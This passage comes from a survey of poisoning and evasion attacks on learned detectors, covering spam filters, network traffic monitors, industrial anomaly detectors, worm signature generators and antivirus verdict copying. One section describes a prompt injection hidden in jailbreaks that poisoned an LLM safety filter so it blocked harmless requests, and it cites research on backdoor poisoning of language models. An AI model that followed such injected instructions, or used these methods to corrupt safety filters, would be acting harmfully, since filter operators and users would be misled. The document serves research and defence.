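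The size of the attack also makes Bursztein's recommended cap on each contributor's share of the training data less effective. A cap works against a few accounts that vote thousands of times but does little against a million accounts that each vote a few times. To catch those, the provider has to look for coordinated behaviour, as Ramachandran and colleagues did.

Attackers can also report legitimate material as abusive. Bursztein describes a black-market advertisement that discussed how to "use Google" to destroy a competitor, and a group of 4chan users who left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app in 2017. Neither example involves email, but a mail filter that acts on spam reports has a similar weakness. Bursztein advises that reports should not trigger a penalty directly, and that the service should first check whether they are genuine and then weigh them against other evidence.

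### Poisoning filters built on language models

Much of the recent research on poisoning text filters concerns language models, and some of it uses the word "poisoning" loosely. For example, *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection* (2025) uses the term for training spam filters on one collection of mail and testing them on another, which is a problem of unrepresentative data and involves no attacker. Security teams that use a language model to sort alerts face a more direct threat. *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* (2025) shows that poisoned training can make such a model misclassify alerts.

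The closest modern counterpart to the SpamBayes attack targets the filters that screen requests to chatbots. These filters look for jailbreaks, requests worded to make a chatbot do something it should refuse. In a scheme called Rapid Response, a second language model writes variations on any new jailbreak that gets past the filter. The defender labels the variations unsafe and retrains the filter on them, so that it learns to recognise the whole family of similar jailbreaks from a few examples. Anthropic uses a version of this scheme.

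In *Rapid Poison*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) attacked a reconstruction of the scheme that used Meta's Llama Guard 4 as the filter and Google's Gemini models to write the variations. As with SpamBayes, the attacker could supply only material that the defender would label as harmful. The attacker hid a prompt injection inside a working jailbreak. Gemini then often wrote harmless text of the attacker's choosing instead of variations on the jailbreak, and this text entered the training data labelled "unsafe".

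The filter then learned to associate some innocent property of the text with danger, much as SpamBayes learned to associate ordinary words with spam. Huang and colleagues poisoned at most 1% of the 6,000 training texts, which took only 18 jailbreaks because Gemini turned each one into about three texts. They measured how often the filter blocked harmless requests:

| Target of the attack | Harmless requests of that kind blocked |
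|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 100% |
| Questions in plain text | 91% |
| Professional law | 98% |
| Econometrics | 96% |
| High school biology | 47% |

Without poisoning, the filter blocked almost none of these requests. When the researchers targeted a single subject, the filter blocked an average of 4.7% of harmless questions on other subjects, so a provider that checked only its overall error rate could miss the attack. They could also make the filter block nearly all harmless requests that mentioned a particular company's chatbot, an attack similar to the contractor's trick of blocking a rival's bid.

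The results for ordinary requests of every kind are less clear. The paper's introduction reports that the filter blocked up to 88% of them at a poisoning rate of 1%, but its detailed results show 39% to 50% blocked at a rate of 5%. Huang and colleagues also used poisoning to make the filter miss real jailbreaks.

This attack avoids the main practical weakness of the dictionary attack, the need to send a huge volume of text, because the defender's own system multiplies the poisoned examples. The percentage of training data that is poisoned may also be a poor guide to how many examples an attacker needs. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that the number of examples needed to plant a backdoor in a language model hardly depends on how much other training data there is. SpamBayes behaves similarly with very rare words. If a word appears in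 only five legitimate messages, about 100 attack messages will outweigh them whether the filter has learned from 10,000 messages or 100,000.

In one of two defences that Huang and colleagues tested, another language model inspected each jailbreak before Gemini saw it. It missed 10.3% of the poisoned jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the others. An attacker may need only 18 poisoned jailbreaks to get through, so this defence would make an attack harder but probably not prevent one.

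The other defence replaced Gemini with a model that Meta had trained to resist prompt injection. The new model did not follow the hidden instructions, and the share of harmless law questions that the filter blocked fell from 98% to zero. However, the researchers used fixed, handwritten instructions and did not adapt them to the new model. They cite other work in which attackers who did adapt their attacks got past the same model.

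## A backbone traffic monitor trained to accept an attack by slow change

The SpamBayes attack made a filter block legitimate mail. Several of the same Berkeley researchers, with colleagues at Intel, studied the opposite failure, in which an attacker trains a detector to miss an attack. The detector they studied monitors backbone networks, the high-capacity networks that carry traffic between cities. The attacker plans a denial-of-service attack, sending a flood of traffic across the backbone to overwhelm a victim. To hide the flood, the attacker first sends harmless extra traffic, known as chaff, while the monitor is learning what normal traffic looks like.

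### Measuring what the usual patterns leave over

Lakhina, Crovella and Diot published the detector in 2004. A backbone connects several sites where customers' traffic enters and leaves. Its operator wants to know when traffic on one route, such as Chicago to Los Angeles, is unusually heavy. But they can readily measure only the total traffic on each link, which combines traffic from many routes.

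The researchers used records from Abilene, the backbone of the US research network Internet2. Abilene had 12 sites and therefore 144 routes, including those for traffic that enters and leaves at the same site. The records give the traffic volume on 54 links every five minutes, or 2,016 times a week. Thirty of these links run between sites, and the rest carry customers' traffic into or out of a site.

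The 54 volumes tend to rise and fall together, so a few patterns can describe most of the changes. The detector finds these patterns with principal component analysis (PCA), which treats each set of 54 volumes as a point in 54-dimensional space. PCA finds the direction in which the points vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures the most remaining variation, and so on. Four directions were enough to capture most of the variation in Abilene's traffic.

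The detector then calculates how much of the current traffic these directions cannot explain. Nelson (2010), in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, a dissertation by one of the Berkeley researchers, gives a formula equivalent to this one:

*r* = ‖(I − VVᵀ)(*x* − *c*)‖²

Here *x* is the list of 54 volumes from one five-minute interval, *c* is the list of their averages in the training data, and V contains the four learned directions. Multiplying the difference *x* − *c* by VVᵀ gives the part that the four directions can reproduce. I is the identity matrix, which leaves the difference unchanged, so I − VVᵀ keeps only the part they cannot reproduce. The detector squares each of the 54 leftover values and adds the squares to get *r*, which measures how far the traffic is from any mixture of the usual patterns. It raises an alarm if *r* exceeds a threshold.

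When volume rises on most links during a busy morning, the remainder can stay small because the links get busier in the usual proportions. A flood raises the volume only on the links along its route. The usual patterns can rarely reproduce that increase, so the remainder is large.

The detector had problems even without an attacker. In *Sensitivity of PCA for Traffic Anomaly Detection*, Ringberg, Soule and colleagues examined a week of traffic from Abilene and a second backbone, Geant, and found PCA hard to tune well in practice. According to Nelson, they also showed that a routing outage during training can distort the learned patterns.

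### How chaff turns a learned direction

PCA's directions are based on variance, which measures how widely values spread around their average. The chaff has to fluctuate, because steady extra traffic would only raise the average that the detector subtracts and would have little effect on the directions.

Suppose a network has only two links, A and B. Traffic on A rises and falls by about 10 units while traffic on B stays constant, so a detector that learns a single direction learns the one along A. A flood that adds 30 units to B lies entirely outside that direction, leaving a remainder of 30², or 900. If the threshold is 500, the detector raises an alarm.

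Now suppose the attacker spends the training week sending chaff over B that rises and falls in step with the traffic on A. The learned direction turns until it lies halfway between A and B, and the detector treats a joint rise on both links as normal. When the same flood arrives, the detector splits it into two parts. A rise of 15 units on each link fits the learned pattern. What is left is 15 units too few on A and 15 too many on B, so the remainder is 15² + 15², or 450. The flood is as large as before but raises no alarm. (The example keeps the threshold fixed, although a real detector would recalculate it after training.)

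On a real backbone, the attacker sends chaff along the whole route the flood will later take. The researchers assumed the attacker controls a router or customers' computers at the site where the route begins. This attacker can add traffic but can't remove or delay other people's traffic or falsify the measurements.

Nelson describes attackers with three levels of knowledge. The least informed adds chaff at random. A better-informed attacker can see how busy the entry link is and sends more chaff when it is busier than usual, much as in the two-link example. The third knows the traffic on every link, including future traffic. Nobody could know that, but the case helps show the most damage this kind of poisoning could do.

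*Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008), a two-page summary, reported the first results. The detector missed 4% of floods when trained on clean data. An attacker who watched the entry link could double that rate by adding an average of 4% to the traffic on the links along the route for one week. Adding 10% raised the miss rate to 24%. Random chaff was less effective.

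At a miss rate of 24%, the detector would still catch about three floods in four. It checks each five-minute interval separately, so it would have more chances to catch a longer flood. But an attacker can make detection less likely by choosing the route carefully. Nelson found that even on clean data, traffic on two routes between Chicago and Los Angeles left consistently small remainders, which made floods there easier to hide.

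### Slow poisoning

A large amount of chaff may itself look suspicious. Because the operator retrains the detector weekly, the attacker can avoid this by starting with a small amount and adding more each week.

A toy detector makes the arithmetic clear. It raises an alarm when traffic is more than 20% above the previous week's level. If traffic jumps from 100 units to 150, the detector catches it, because the limit is 120. If the attacker instead increases traffic by 15% a week, it passes 150 in the third week without an alarm:

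| Week | Traffic | Alarm limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | |
| 1 | 115 | 120 |
| 2 | 132 | 138 |
| 3 | 152 | 159 |

Retraining the monitor only on traffic that triggered no alarm would not help, because the attacker's traffic never triggered one. Comparing traffic with its level a month earlier would reveal the growth, but it would also flag a network whose legitimate traffic had grown just as fast.

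The researchers named this the Boiling Frog attack, after the story of a frog that doesn't notice its water slowly heating. In the 2008 summary, Rubinstein and colleagues reported a 50% chance of evasion after three weeks in which the volume grew by 5% a week. That growth compounds to about 16%, which may partly explain why the attack did better than a single week of 10% chaff.

The group's later work supports this pattern. Nelson describes tests in which the chaff grew by 1%, 2%, 5% or 15% a week. The two faster schedules raised the miss rate significantly within a few weeks, while the slower ones took many weeks but were harder to notice. *Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors*, published in 2009, found that gradual poisoning needed much less chaff and took only moderately longer.

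How far an attacker can move a detector depends partly on how long the detector keeps old data. Nelson illustrates gradual poisoning with a simpler detector that calculates the average of its training points and accepts anything within a fixed distance *R* of it. The attacker keeps adding points just inside the limit, each of which pulls the average a little closer to the planned attack. If the detector starts with *n* points and never discards any, moving the average by a distance *D* takes about this many attack points:

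*n*(e^(*D*/*R*) − 1)

If the detector starts with 1,000 points and keeps all its data, the attacker must add about 6,400 points to move the average by 2*R* and about 147,000 to move it by 5*R*. If the detector stays at 1,000 points by removing a point at the current average for each new one, the attacker needs 2,000 points to move the average by 2*R* and 5,000 to move it by 5*R*. Keeping old data makes slow poisoning much harder, but it also makes the detector slower to adapt to legitimate changes. These figures assume that no legitimate points arrive to pull the average back. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* works out limits on such attacks when the attacker controls only part of the traffic or must keep the false positive rate low.

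### ANTIDOTE

Letting PCA learn more directions, a simple defense, did not protect the detector in the 2008 tests. In *Antidote*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) proposed changing how the detector measures variation.

Variance squares each value's distance from the average, so a few extreme values can dominate it. ANTIDOTE replaces it with the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance from the median. For the numbers 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12, the variance is 2 and the median absolute deviation is 1. If the 12 becomes 60, the variance rises to 409, but the median absolute deviation is still 1. Chaff that relies on a few large swings therefore has much less influence on the learned directions. ANTIDOTE finds these directions with an existing algorithm called PCA-Grid.

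ANTIDOTE also needs a new threshold. The original detector sets its threshold by assuming that prediction errors follow a normal distribution. The researchers saw more large errors than that distribution predicts, and with PCA-Grid the old threshold would have flagged too much ordinary traffic. ANTIDOTE instead assumes a Laplace distribution, which allows for more large errors.

Nelson compared the two detectors across a range of thresholds to see how many false alarms each raised for a given detection rate. On clean data, ANTIDOTE performed about as well as the original detector, with a loss Nelson calls insignificant. With 10% chaff, the original did much worse, while ANTIDOTE declined only slightly. With moderate amounts of chaff, the original came close to guessing at random. ANTIDOTE also protected nearly all of the 144 routes, so an attacker could not easily escape detection by choosing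 a different route.

Even a median can move a long way once more than half of the measurements are contaminated, so an attacker who can send chaff most of the time may still have some success. A detector that ignores unusual training data may also be slow to learn a legitimate new pattern.

### Water plants: resistance, then a reversal

A poisoning attack on an industrial plant could cause physical damage. The plant's sensors measure quantities such as water levels and flows, and a controller operates pumps and valves in response. If an attacker makes the sensor in a nearly full water tank report a low level, the controller keeps filling the tank until it overflows. A detector can flag the false reading because it does not fit the readings from related equipment.

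In *Can't Boil This Frog*, Kravchik and Shabtai (2020) tried to poison such a detector. The detector used an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a set of readings and then reconstructs them. After training on normal data, it reconstructs normal readings well and unusual ones badly, so a large reconstruction error triggers an alarm. The attacker controls a sensor and knows everything about the detector, including when the operator retrains it. Every poisoned reading has to avoid an alarm, because the detector learns only from data that did not trigger one. The poisoned detector must also continue to accept normal data.

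The researchers used two methods to choose the false readings. One moves step by step from normal readings towards the planned attack and takes smaller steps when an alarm occurs. The other calculates how each false reading would change the network during training. They tested both on recordings from SWaT, a small working water-treatment plant built for research in Singapore.

Neither method could hide any of the ten attacks at full strength. The researchers found weakened versions of four attacks that got through, and one of them needed no poisoning because its error was already below the threshold. Lowering the threshold from 0.2 to 0.1 stopped that one, and adding two related sensors to the model stopped the other three.

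Kravchik and Shabtai suggest that physical processes make poisoning difficult. A tank's water level depends on how much water flows in and out, so a false level conflicts with other readings the attacker does not control. Their network was also small, and they think it could not learn to accept the attack without misjudging normal data.

Two years later, a larger study largely reversed this result. *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) retested seven of the ten SWaT attacks with detectors that read different numbers of consecutive measurements at a time. Each poison sample in the table is a whole series of false readings.

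| Measurements read at a time | Attacks hidden by the step-by-step method | Poison samples needed | Attacks hidden by the calculated method | Poison samples needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 of 7 | 1–11 | 6 of 7 | 1 |
| 10 | 6 of 7 | 1–31 | 5 of 7 | 1–9 |
| 20 | 6 of 7 | 4–35 | 5 of 7 | 5–21 |
| 30 | 6 of 7 | 5–39 | 4 of 7 | 9–11 |

The detectors in these tests modelled three or four sensors each, and three of the attacks faced the stricter threshold of 0.1. So neither remedy from 2020 was reliable. Reading more measurements at a time usually forced the attacker to use more poison, but did not prevent most of the attacks.

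The two studies are not directly comparable. The first used the recorded attacks, some of which included readings far outside the range of the training data. In one attack, a water-level reading reached 1.81 on a scale where the highest value in training was 1. The second study recreated the attacks by altering recordings of normal operation, and it changed no reading by more than the width of the sensor's normal range. It also used a modified network and left out three attacks, including two with a magnitude of more than 22 on the same scale. Its results are good evidence that poisoning can hide plausible false readings, but weaker evidence that it can hide extreme ones.

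Both sets of water-plant tests also used fixed recordings. In a working plant, the controller reacts to false readings while the attacker is still poisoning the detector, which may expose the attacker or spoil the planned attack. Kravchik and colleagues tried the step-by-step method on a simulated chemical plant whose controller does react, and report that these reactions made poisoning harder.

Time is another obstacle. The researchers retrained the detector after every poison sample. If a plant retrained weekly, an attack that needed one sample would take a week to prepare, and one that needed 39 would take about nine months. Normal changes at the plant could undo some of the poisoning during that time.

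### Detectors trained by several organisations

The attacker's share of the training data also matters. The Abilene attacker controlled traffic from one site, whereas the attacker modelled by Yang and colleagues supplied all the new training files. Federated learning falls between these cases. It lets several organisations train a shared intrusion detector without revealing their traffic to one another. Each trains a copy on its own traffic and sends the changes to a coordinator, which averages them and returns the updated model.

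An attacker who controls one participant can submit false changes directly, without generating any traffic. Suppose 20 organisations take part and the attacker wants to raise one of the model's internal values by 1. If the other 19 propose no change, the attacker can propose an increase of 20, and the average will be 1. The coordinator can block this by limiting each proposed change to 1. The attacker can then raise the value by only 0.05 per round, but could still reach the goal in 20 rounds if the others never reversed the increases.

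Taking the median of the proposals instead of the average would stop this attacker, for the same reason that ANTIDOTE resists a few extreme measurements. But if one participant is a hospital and the others are universities, the hospital's honest proposals may look as unusual as an attacker's. A coordinator who always ignored them would produce a detector poorly suited to the hospital's network.

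## Signature makers and antivirus firms taught to block harmless things

A program that writes signatures for new attacks has to learn from material that attackers wrote, so an attacker may control nearly all of its attack examples. Researchers built such programs in the mid-2000s to stop worms, which copy themselves from computer to computer over a network. An analyst needed hours or days to write a signature for a new worm, and a fast worm could spread widely in that time. Antivirus firms later had a similar problem when they learned from each other's verdicts.

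### How Polygraph wrote a signature

The earliest of these programs looked for one long run of bytes that all copies of a worm shared. Honeycomb, according to its University of Cambridge page, analysed traffic to honeypots, decoy computers that nobody has a legitimate reason to contact. Autograph collected traffic from computers that had been caught scanning a network for targets. EarlyBird looked for 40-byte sequences that many computers were sending to many others.

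A worm's author can defeat all three by encrypting each copy differently. *Polygraph* (2005), by Newsome, Karp and Song, presented a system for catching these "polymorphic" worms. The three researchers examined more than fifteen software vulnerabilities and found that nearly all of them force an attack to include some fixed content. For example, a web server may reach the faulty part of its code only if a request contains certain keywords. These fixed pieces are often only a few bytes long, so each also turns up in harmless traffic, but the combination is much rarer.

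Polygraph starts with two pools of traffic, one suspicious and one harmless, which another program has already separated. It extracts tokens, which are byte sequences of some minimum length that occur in at least *K* of the *n* suspicious samples. It ignores any sequence that occurs only as part of a longer token, so "TTP" doesn't count if it always appears inside "HTTP". Polygraph can combine the tokens into three types of signature. A conjunction signature matches traffic that contains every token, and a token-subsequence signature also requires them to be in the right order. A Bayes signature gives each token a score and matches when the combined score passes a threshold, much as SpamBayes does with words.

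### Red herrings in real attacks

A year later the same researchers showed how to mislead their own system. The attacker in Newsome, Karp and Song, in *Paragraph* (2006), adds irrelevant features to real attack samples and later leaves them out. Suppose an attack needs only features A and B to work, and the attacker also puts C and D in the first copies. A conjunction signature then develops like this:

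| Features in the copies sent | Signature in use | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | None | Attack succeeds; program learns A + B + C + D |
| A, B, C | A + B + C + D | Attack succeeds; program learns A + B + C |
| A, B | A + B + C | Attack succeeds; program learns A + B |
| A, B | A + B | Attack blocked |

Every label was correct, because every sample was an attack. The program wrongly treated whatever the samples had in common as essential. The program does recover, but the attacker can repeat the attack with each irrelevant feature.

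An attacker can plant far more than two. Newsome and colleagues fitted 400 into the 800 bytes of padding that a real attack on a web server needed anyway. They then modelled a worm that picks addresses at random on an internet with a million vulnerable computers and 1,000 addresses where the signature maker collects samples, so the worm at first infects about 1,000 computers for each sample the signature maker receives.

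The researchers assumed that five samples were enough to produce a correct signature for an ordinary polymorphic worm, which by then had infected 4,990 computers. That is 0.5% of the total, though the paper misprints it as .0499%. With 400 planted features, the program needed 400 samples, and the worm infected 330,000 computers, or 33%. (The number is lower than 400,000 because the worm increasingly hits computers it has already infected.)

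The model favours the defender because each new signature reaches every network instantly. In practice, the worm would also keep spreading while each of the 400 updates was on its way. However, the attacker has to find out when a new signature is in use before dropping the next feature.

A randomised version of the attack avoids this. Each copy includes each of α planted features with probability *p*. After *s* samples, about α*p*ˢ of the features will have appeared in all of them by chance, and the signature requires every one. The expected share of new copies that escape is:

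F(*s*) = 1 − *p*^(α*p*ˢ)

With 400 features and *p* at 0.995, about 242 features remain in the signature after 100 samples, and the signature misses 70% of new copies. Tests with Polygraph agreed with the formula. In the worm model, with *p* at 0.999, this version infected 305,000 computers. Hamsa, a newer signature maker, missed 5% of copies where Polygraph missed 70%, because it stops adding features once a signature is rare enough in harmless traffic.

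Polygraph's Bayes signatures resisted both versions. The program sets their threshold using harmless traffic, so extra features only raise an attack's score. Newsome and colleagues defeated these signatures by adding features from legitimate requests to the attack samples. Suppose one kind of request makes up 5% of harmless traffic and usually contains the same ten features. The attacker puts three of the ten, chosen at random, in each attack sample. Each feature then appears in 30% of attacks and 5% of harmless requests, so it multiplies a request's score by 6. If the attack's own fixed content appears in every attack and in one harmless request in 1,000, it multiplies the score by 1,000.

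An attack with three borrowed features scores 1,000 × 6³, or 216,000. A legitimate request that contains all ten features scores 6¹⁰, or about 60 million. Any threshold low enough to catch the attack also blocks those requests, and collecting more samples doesn't help. The attacker can also choose which kind of legitimate request is at risk of being blocked, much as the contractor who poisoned a mail filter targeted a rival's bid.

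### Allergy attacks

Blocking legitimate traffic can also be the attacker's main aim. *Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation* (Chung and Mok, 2006) describes an availability violation in which the attacker gets a signature maker to write a signature for normal requests, so that the network's own defences cut off its users.

They tested this attack on Autograph. The attacker first makes a few computers behave like scanners, so that Autograph treats their traffic as suspicious. Those computers then send pieces of an ordinary request for a web page. Honeycomb had a similar weakness because it treated anything sent to a honeypot as malicious, and an attacker can send a honeypot a normal request.

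Autograph can keep a blacklist of content that appears in normal traffic, which it must not use in signatures. But it divides traffic into blocks and blacklists whole blocks, so a string that spans two blocks may still end up in a signature. For example, if "news" and "paper" are blacklisted, "wspa" is not, even though the word "newspaper" contains it.

Chung and Mok targeted three pages on the University of Texas website, using two attacking computers and blacklisting all the blocks from the three requests beforehand. At every setting where the pieces were long enough to use, at least eight of ten rounds produced a signature that would block the page. Many of the signatures would have blocked every web request from Internet Explorer, then a very popular browser. They fed Autograph only the recorded attack traffic, so they did not test how well the attack works amid the scans and worms on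 a real network. They argue that a few more attacking computers would make up for the effect of that other traffic.

An operator could check each new signature against a large collection of normal traffic. Chung and Mok doubt that this would be fast enough, and they describe an attack that would pass the check. Many news sites put the date in the address of each article. If an attacker gets the program to write a signature containing a date next month, the signature will match nothing in today's traffic, but when that date arrives it will block that day's articles.

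Chung and Mok attribute the problem to these programs choosing bytes without considering what the bytes do. A better method is to run the vulnerable software, watch an attack take it over, and identify which parts of the input were responsible. Newsome and colleagues recommend more research on this method because it would ignore irrelevant padding. It is harder to deploy, because every monitoring point has to run the vulnerable software, and it can fail if the program doesn't finish the analysis. One proposed system built its signature from part of the memory address that an attack writes. Unless the system checks that the address leads to the attacker's code, an attacker can choose an address whose bytes also occur in a legitimate request.

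### How quickly a signature maker can recover

A cleverer algorithm could avoid some of these delays, but not all of them. In *Limits of Learning-based Signature Generation with Adversaries*, Venkataraman, Blum and Song calculated how many mistakes an attacker can force on any program that learns signatures from patterns in traffic. They assume that the correct signature is a conjunction of *n* tokens and that the attacker can hide each token among decoys, leaving *r* equally plausible candidates for each. This makes *r*ⁿ signatures possible. The attacker can arrange the samples so that each mistake rules out no more than about half of them, and so force at least *n* log₂ *r* mistakes.

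The minimum is much higher for a program that may make only one kind of error. The last column shows the result for four tokens with 16 candidates each:

| Errors the program may make | Mistakes an attacker can force | With *n* = 4, *r* = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Both kinds | *n* log₂ *r* | 16 |
| No false positives | *n*(*r* − 1) | 60 |
| No false negatives | *r*ⁿ − 1 | 65,535 |

The second row describes the attack on Polygraph's conjunction signatures. Four tokens with 15 decoys each make 60 decoys, and the attacker drops them one at a time. A program that sometimes risks blocking harmless traffic can learn faster, because it can test a shorter signature before the attacker has dropped every decoy, but an operator who worries about false alarms is unlikely to allow this. Insisting on no false negatives is far worse, because the program then learns only from harmless samples, which contain very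 little information about what an attack looks like.

These limits hold even if every label is correct and the program makes some of its choices at random, although randomness can halve the first figure. They also assume that the correct signature stays the same, so the program eventually finds it. Venkataraman and colleagues found that the limits are lower for attacks that look very different from normal traffic. If no more than half of the correct signature's tokens ever occur together in normal traffic, the minimum number of mistakes in the example falls from 16 to 4 for a common class of algorithms. Automatic signatures may therefore work well against some attacks if the labels are accurate.

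### Antivirus firms that copied each other

Antivirus firms also had to automate. By 2010 they were receiving tens of thousands of files a day, too many for analysts to examine by hand. To keep up, they exchanged samples, licensed each other's detection engines and used VirusTotal, which sent each firm files that its own product had missed.

Product tests encouraged firms to copy verdicts as well. Kaspersky's *On the way to better testing*, published in 2010 by the Russian antivirus company, explains that testers used collections of up to a million files and could check only some of them. They classified many of the others using existing scanners' verdicts. A firm that correctly ignored a harmless file could therefore lose points for missing malware.

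A German computer magazine had already shown the possible consequences with a harmless file it created. It asked Kaspersky to flag the file as malicious and uploaded it to VirusTotal. Some months later, more than 20 scanners were flagging it. Kaspersky repeated the experiment with 20 harmless files and deliberately flagged ten of them. Within ten days, up to 14 other companies had flagged those ten.

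The result was less dramatic than that number makes it seem. *Kaspersky, Virus Total and Unacceptable Shortcuts* (2010), a response from the rival firm ESET, points out that several companies flagged only one or two of the files. Kaspersky accepted that overly sensitive detection rules, not copying, probably explained some of the cases. Its account does not give the results for the ten files it had not flagged, which could have shown how often this happened.

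An accident that same year provides better evidence of copying. In March 2010 the Spanish firm Panda published a harmless file that its own products flagged on purpose, so that customers could check their connection to its servers. As Panda Security's *Automated false positives* recounts, Kaspersky soon wrongly identified the file as Bredolab, a known backdoor program. Over the next two months more than a dozen other scanners did the same. Several products might independently flag an unusual file, but they would be unlikely to give it the same wrong name. Some of them may have used the same licensed engine, which would also spread an error.

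Dr.Web, another Russian firm, ran a similar test without flagging anything itself. Its chief executive, Boris Sharov, told KrebsOnSecurity (2015) that the company sent a testing laboratory two clean files with small changes and told the laboratory they were harmless. Seven antivirus products flagged them at first, and a week later about half of all the products did. Sharov concluded that many firms followed the leading ones.

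ESET argued that firms should check samples before acting on them. In a joint note, Kaspersky's *Cascading false positives*, analysts from both firms agreed that there was nothing wrong with using several scanners to help decide where to look first, but that this was no substitute for examining the file.

### The doctored files of 2012 and 2013

These experiments used files that nobody needed, but on 7 March 2013 Microsoft's antivirus software began flagging programs in everyday use, including a Brother printer installer and a service from the printer maker Epson. Jia and Batchelder, in *Working together to defeat attacks against AV automation*, report that the error affected hundreds of thousands of customers and that Microsoft corrected it within eight hours. They found that someone had poisoned the company's automated systems a day before the flagging began.

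Dennis Batchelder, who directed Microsoft's antimalware research, later explained the trick to Reuters. Someone had inserted malicious code into a legitimate printer file. Microsoft's system correctly classified the altered file as malicious, but it also quarantined the original because the two looked so similar.

The attack could work without a false verdict from another antivirus firm. Suppose a printer program consists of 990 pieces of ordinary code, and the attacker adds ten malicious ones. If an automated system picks one of the 1,000 pieces at random as its signature, there is a 99% chance that the signature will also match the original program. Real systems choose more carefully, but they make the same kind of mistake as Polygraph if they don't identify the harmful part of the file.

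Over the following months, Batchelder's team found hundreds of doctored files, and eventually thousands. In their presentation that October, *Immunity from antimalware automation attacks*, Batchelder and Jia (2013) warned that attackers were probing how antivirus firms' automated systems worked, poisoning their data and exploiting the way the firms shared samples.

Other firms had similar experiences. Avast found many doctored network drivers, with versions for different languages. AVG's former chief technology officer, Yuval Ben-Itzhak, told Reuters that his company had received waves of bad samples, usually four a year, for about four years until early 2013. Kaspersky said that in November 2012 an unknown party had tricked it into flagging files from two internet companies, China's Tencent and Russia's Mail.ru, and from the games platform Steam.

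The damage from the attacks is hard to estimate. Antivirus products raise false alarms for many reasons, and security executives told Reuters that firms often caught these incidents after only a few customers had noticed.

### Who made them?

In August 2015 Reuters reported that Kaspersky had been secretly tricking its rivals for more than ten years, most actively between 2009 and 2013. Its sources were two anonymous former employees who said they were among the few people who knew about the operation. They said Kaspersky researchers spent weeks or months studying competitors' products to learn how to make them flag good files, then anonymously sent doctored files to VirusTotal. They also said co-founder Eugene Kaspersky ordered some of the attacks, partly to punish smaller firms he thought were copying his software.

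In its statement on the article, Kaspersky (2015) called the accusations "meritless and simply false" and described its 2010 test as a single, openly published experiment with harmless files. It repeated that it had been a victim in 2012, and said that leading antivirus firms had met privately in Berlin in October 2013 to discuss the incidents and that it was still unclear who was responsible.

No one has publicly established who made the doctored files. The two former employees' account fits the dates AVG gave and the kind of file Microsoft found. But Microsoft had presented its findings to the industry almost two years before the article appeared, so someone without inside knowledge could also have described the method. The former employees would not describe any particular attack in detail, and Reuters had no evidence linking Kaspersky to the printer incident.

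The company's 2010 complaints about copying show a possible motive, but they are not evidence that it acted on that motive. Its claim to have been a victim doesn't settle the matter either, because the company is the accused party and could have been both a victim and an attacker.

Others in the industry had different suspicions or none. Before the article, Avast's chief operating officer, Ondrej Vlcek, had guessed that the culprits were well-equipped malware writers having fun at the industry's expense. Sharov, a competitor of Kaspersky, was not convinced that the company had deliberately attacked anyone. Batchelder told his staff not to look for the culprit because he thought fixing systems that relied on trust was more important.

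### Changes to the checks

In 2015, security executives told Reuters that false positives had become much less of a problem. Firms were less willing to accept a competitor's verdict and were spending more on finding their own errors. Ben-Itzhak said the problem stopped after AVG set up filters for the bad samples and improved its detection engine. Kaspersky also said it had improved its algorithms. These are the companies' own accounts, and the same improvement would have followed if attackers had given up.

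Testing each new signature on known good files, much as Bursztein advises for mail filters, should catch a signature that matches a common printer driver. This test is less reliable for rare software because, as Sharov admitted, no firm can collect every clean file. Checking every shared sample from scratch would be safer but slower, and would leave customers unprotected from real malware in the meantime.

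Copied verdicts can also mislead people who judge a file by how many products flag it. Suppose each of four products has a 1% chance of wrongly flagging a certain harmless file. The chance that all four flag it is 1 in 100 million if they decide independently, but 1 in 100 if three of them copy the fourth.

In 2010, ESET complained about a test that counted a file as malicious if at least four scanners flagged it. Kamol and colleagues used the same threshold for their 2026 Android collection. Attackers can still try to make several scanners repeat the same mistake by uploading doctored files to threat-intelligence platforms. Researchers can reduce the risk by counting products that use the same engine as one vote, and by having an analyst examine a sample of the files that barely reach the threshold.

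## Harmless content added to spam and malware

Whoever doctored the printer files added malicious code to a harmless program, and antivirus software then blocked the original. An attacker can also do the reverse, adding harmless content to something malicious so that a detector lets it pass. This kind of evasion attack exploits the fact that many detectors work by adding up the evidence for and against.

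### How good words outweigh bad ones

Naive Bayes, the most popular kind of spam filter in the early 2000s, gives a message this score:

score = log [P(spam) / P(ham)] + Σ log [P(*w*|spam) / P(*w*|ham)]

The first term reflects how common spam is overall, and the sum has one term for each word *w*. Words more common in spam raise the score, and words more common in legitimate mail lower it.

Suppose a message scores +6, the filter blocks anything above 0, and the spammer knows some "good" words that each subtract 0.8. Adding seven of them lowers the score only to 0.4, but adding eight lowers it to −0.4, so the message gets through. If the score is the natural logarithm of the odds that the message is spam, a word worth −0.8 is only about 2.2 times as common in legitimate mail as in spam. Yet eight such words cut the filter's estimate of the probability of spam from about 99.8% to 40%, and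 the recipient can still read the whole sales pitch.

The filter goes wrong because it counts each word as a separate piece of evidence, although the spammer added all eight for the same reason. SpamBayes combines its word scores with a different formula, but enough harmless words can mislead it too.

### Finding the words

Paul Graham argued that spammers could not know which words would get a message past a given person's filter. Graham-Cumming tested this on his own filter, POPFile, and presented the results at a 2004 conference at MIT. When he added random words to a short spam message, only 0.04% of the copies got through. He then used a hidden remote image to learn which copies had arrived. After sending 10,000 messages to one user, he had a small set of words that could get spam past that user's filter. An email program that doesn't load remote images blocks this feedback.

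Later that year, Wittel and Wu, in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, tested attacks that used no feedback from the filter and got different results. They took one short spam message, made 1,000 copies for each setting and added random words to each copy. With 100 words from a list of common English words, SpamBayes accepted 94% of the copies as legitimate and was unsure about the rest. Words from a full dictionary worked less well. Even with 400 of them, SpamBayes accepted only 86% of the copies. Training SpamBayes on the original message reduced the acceptance rate for the common-word attack from 94% to 74%. CRM114, another free filter, caught every copy in every test.

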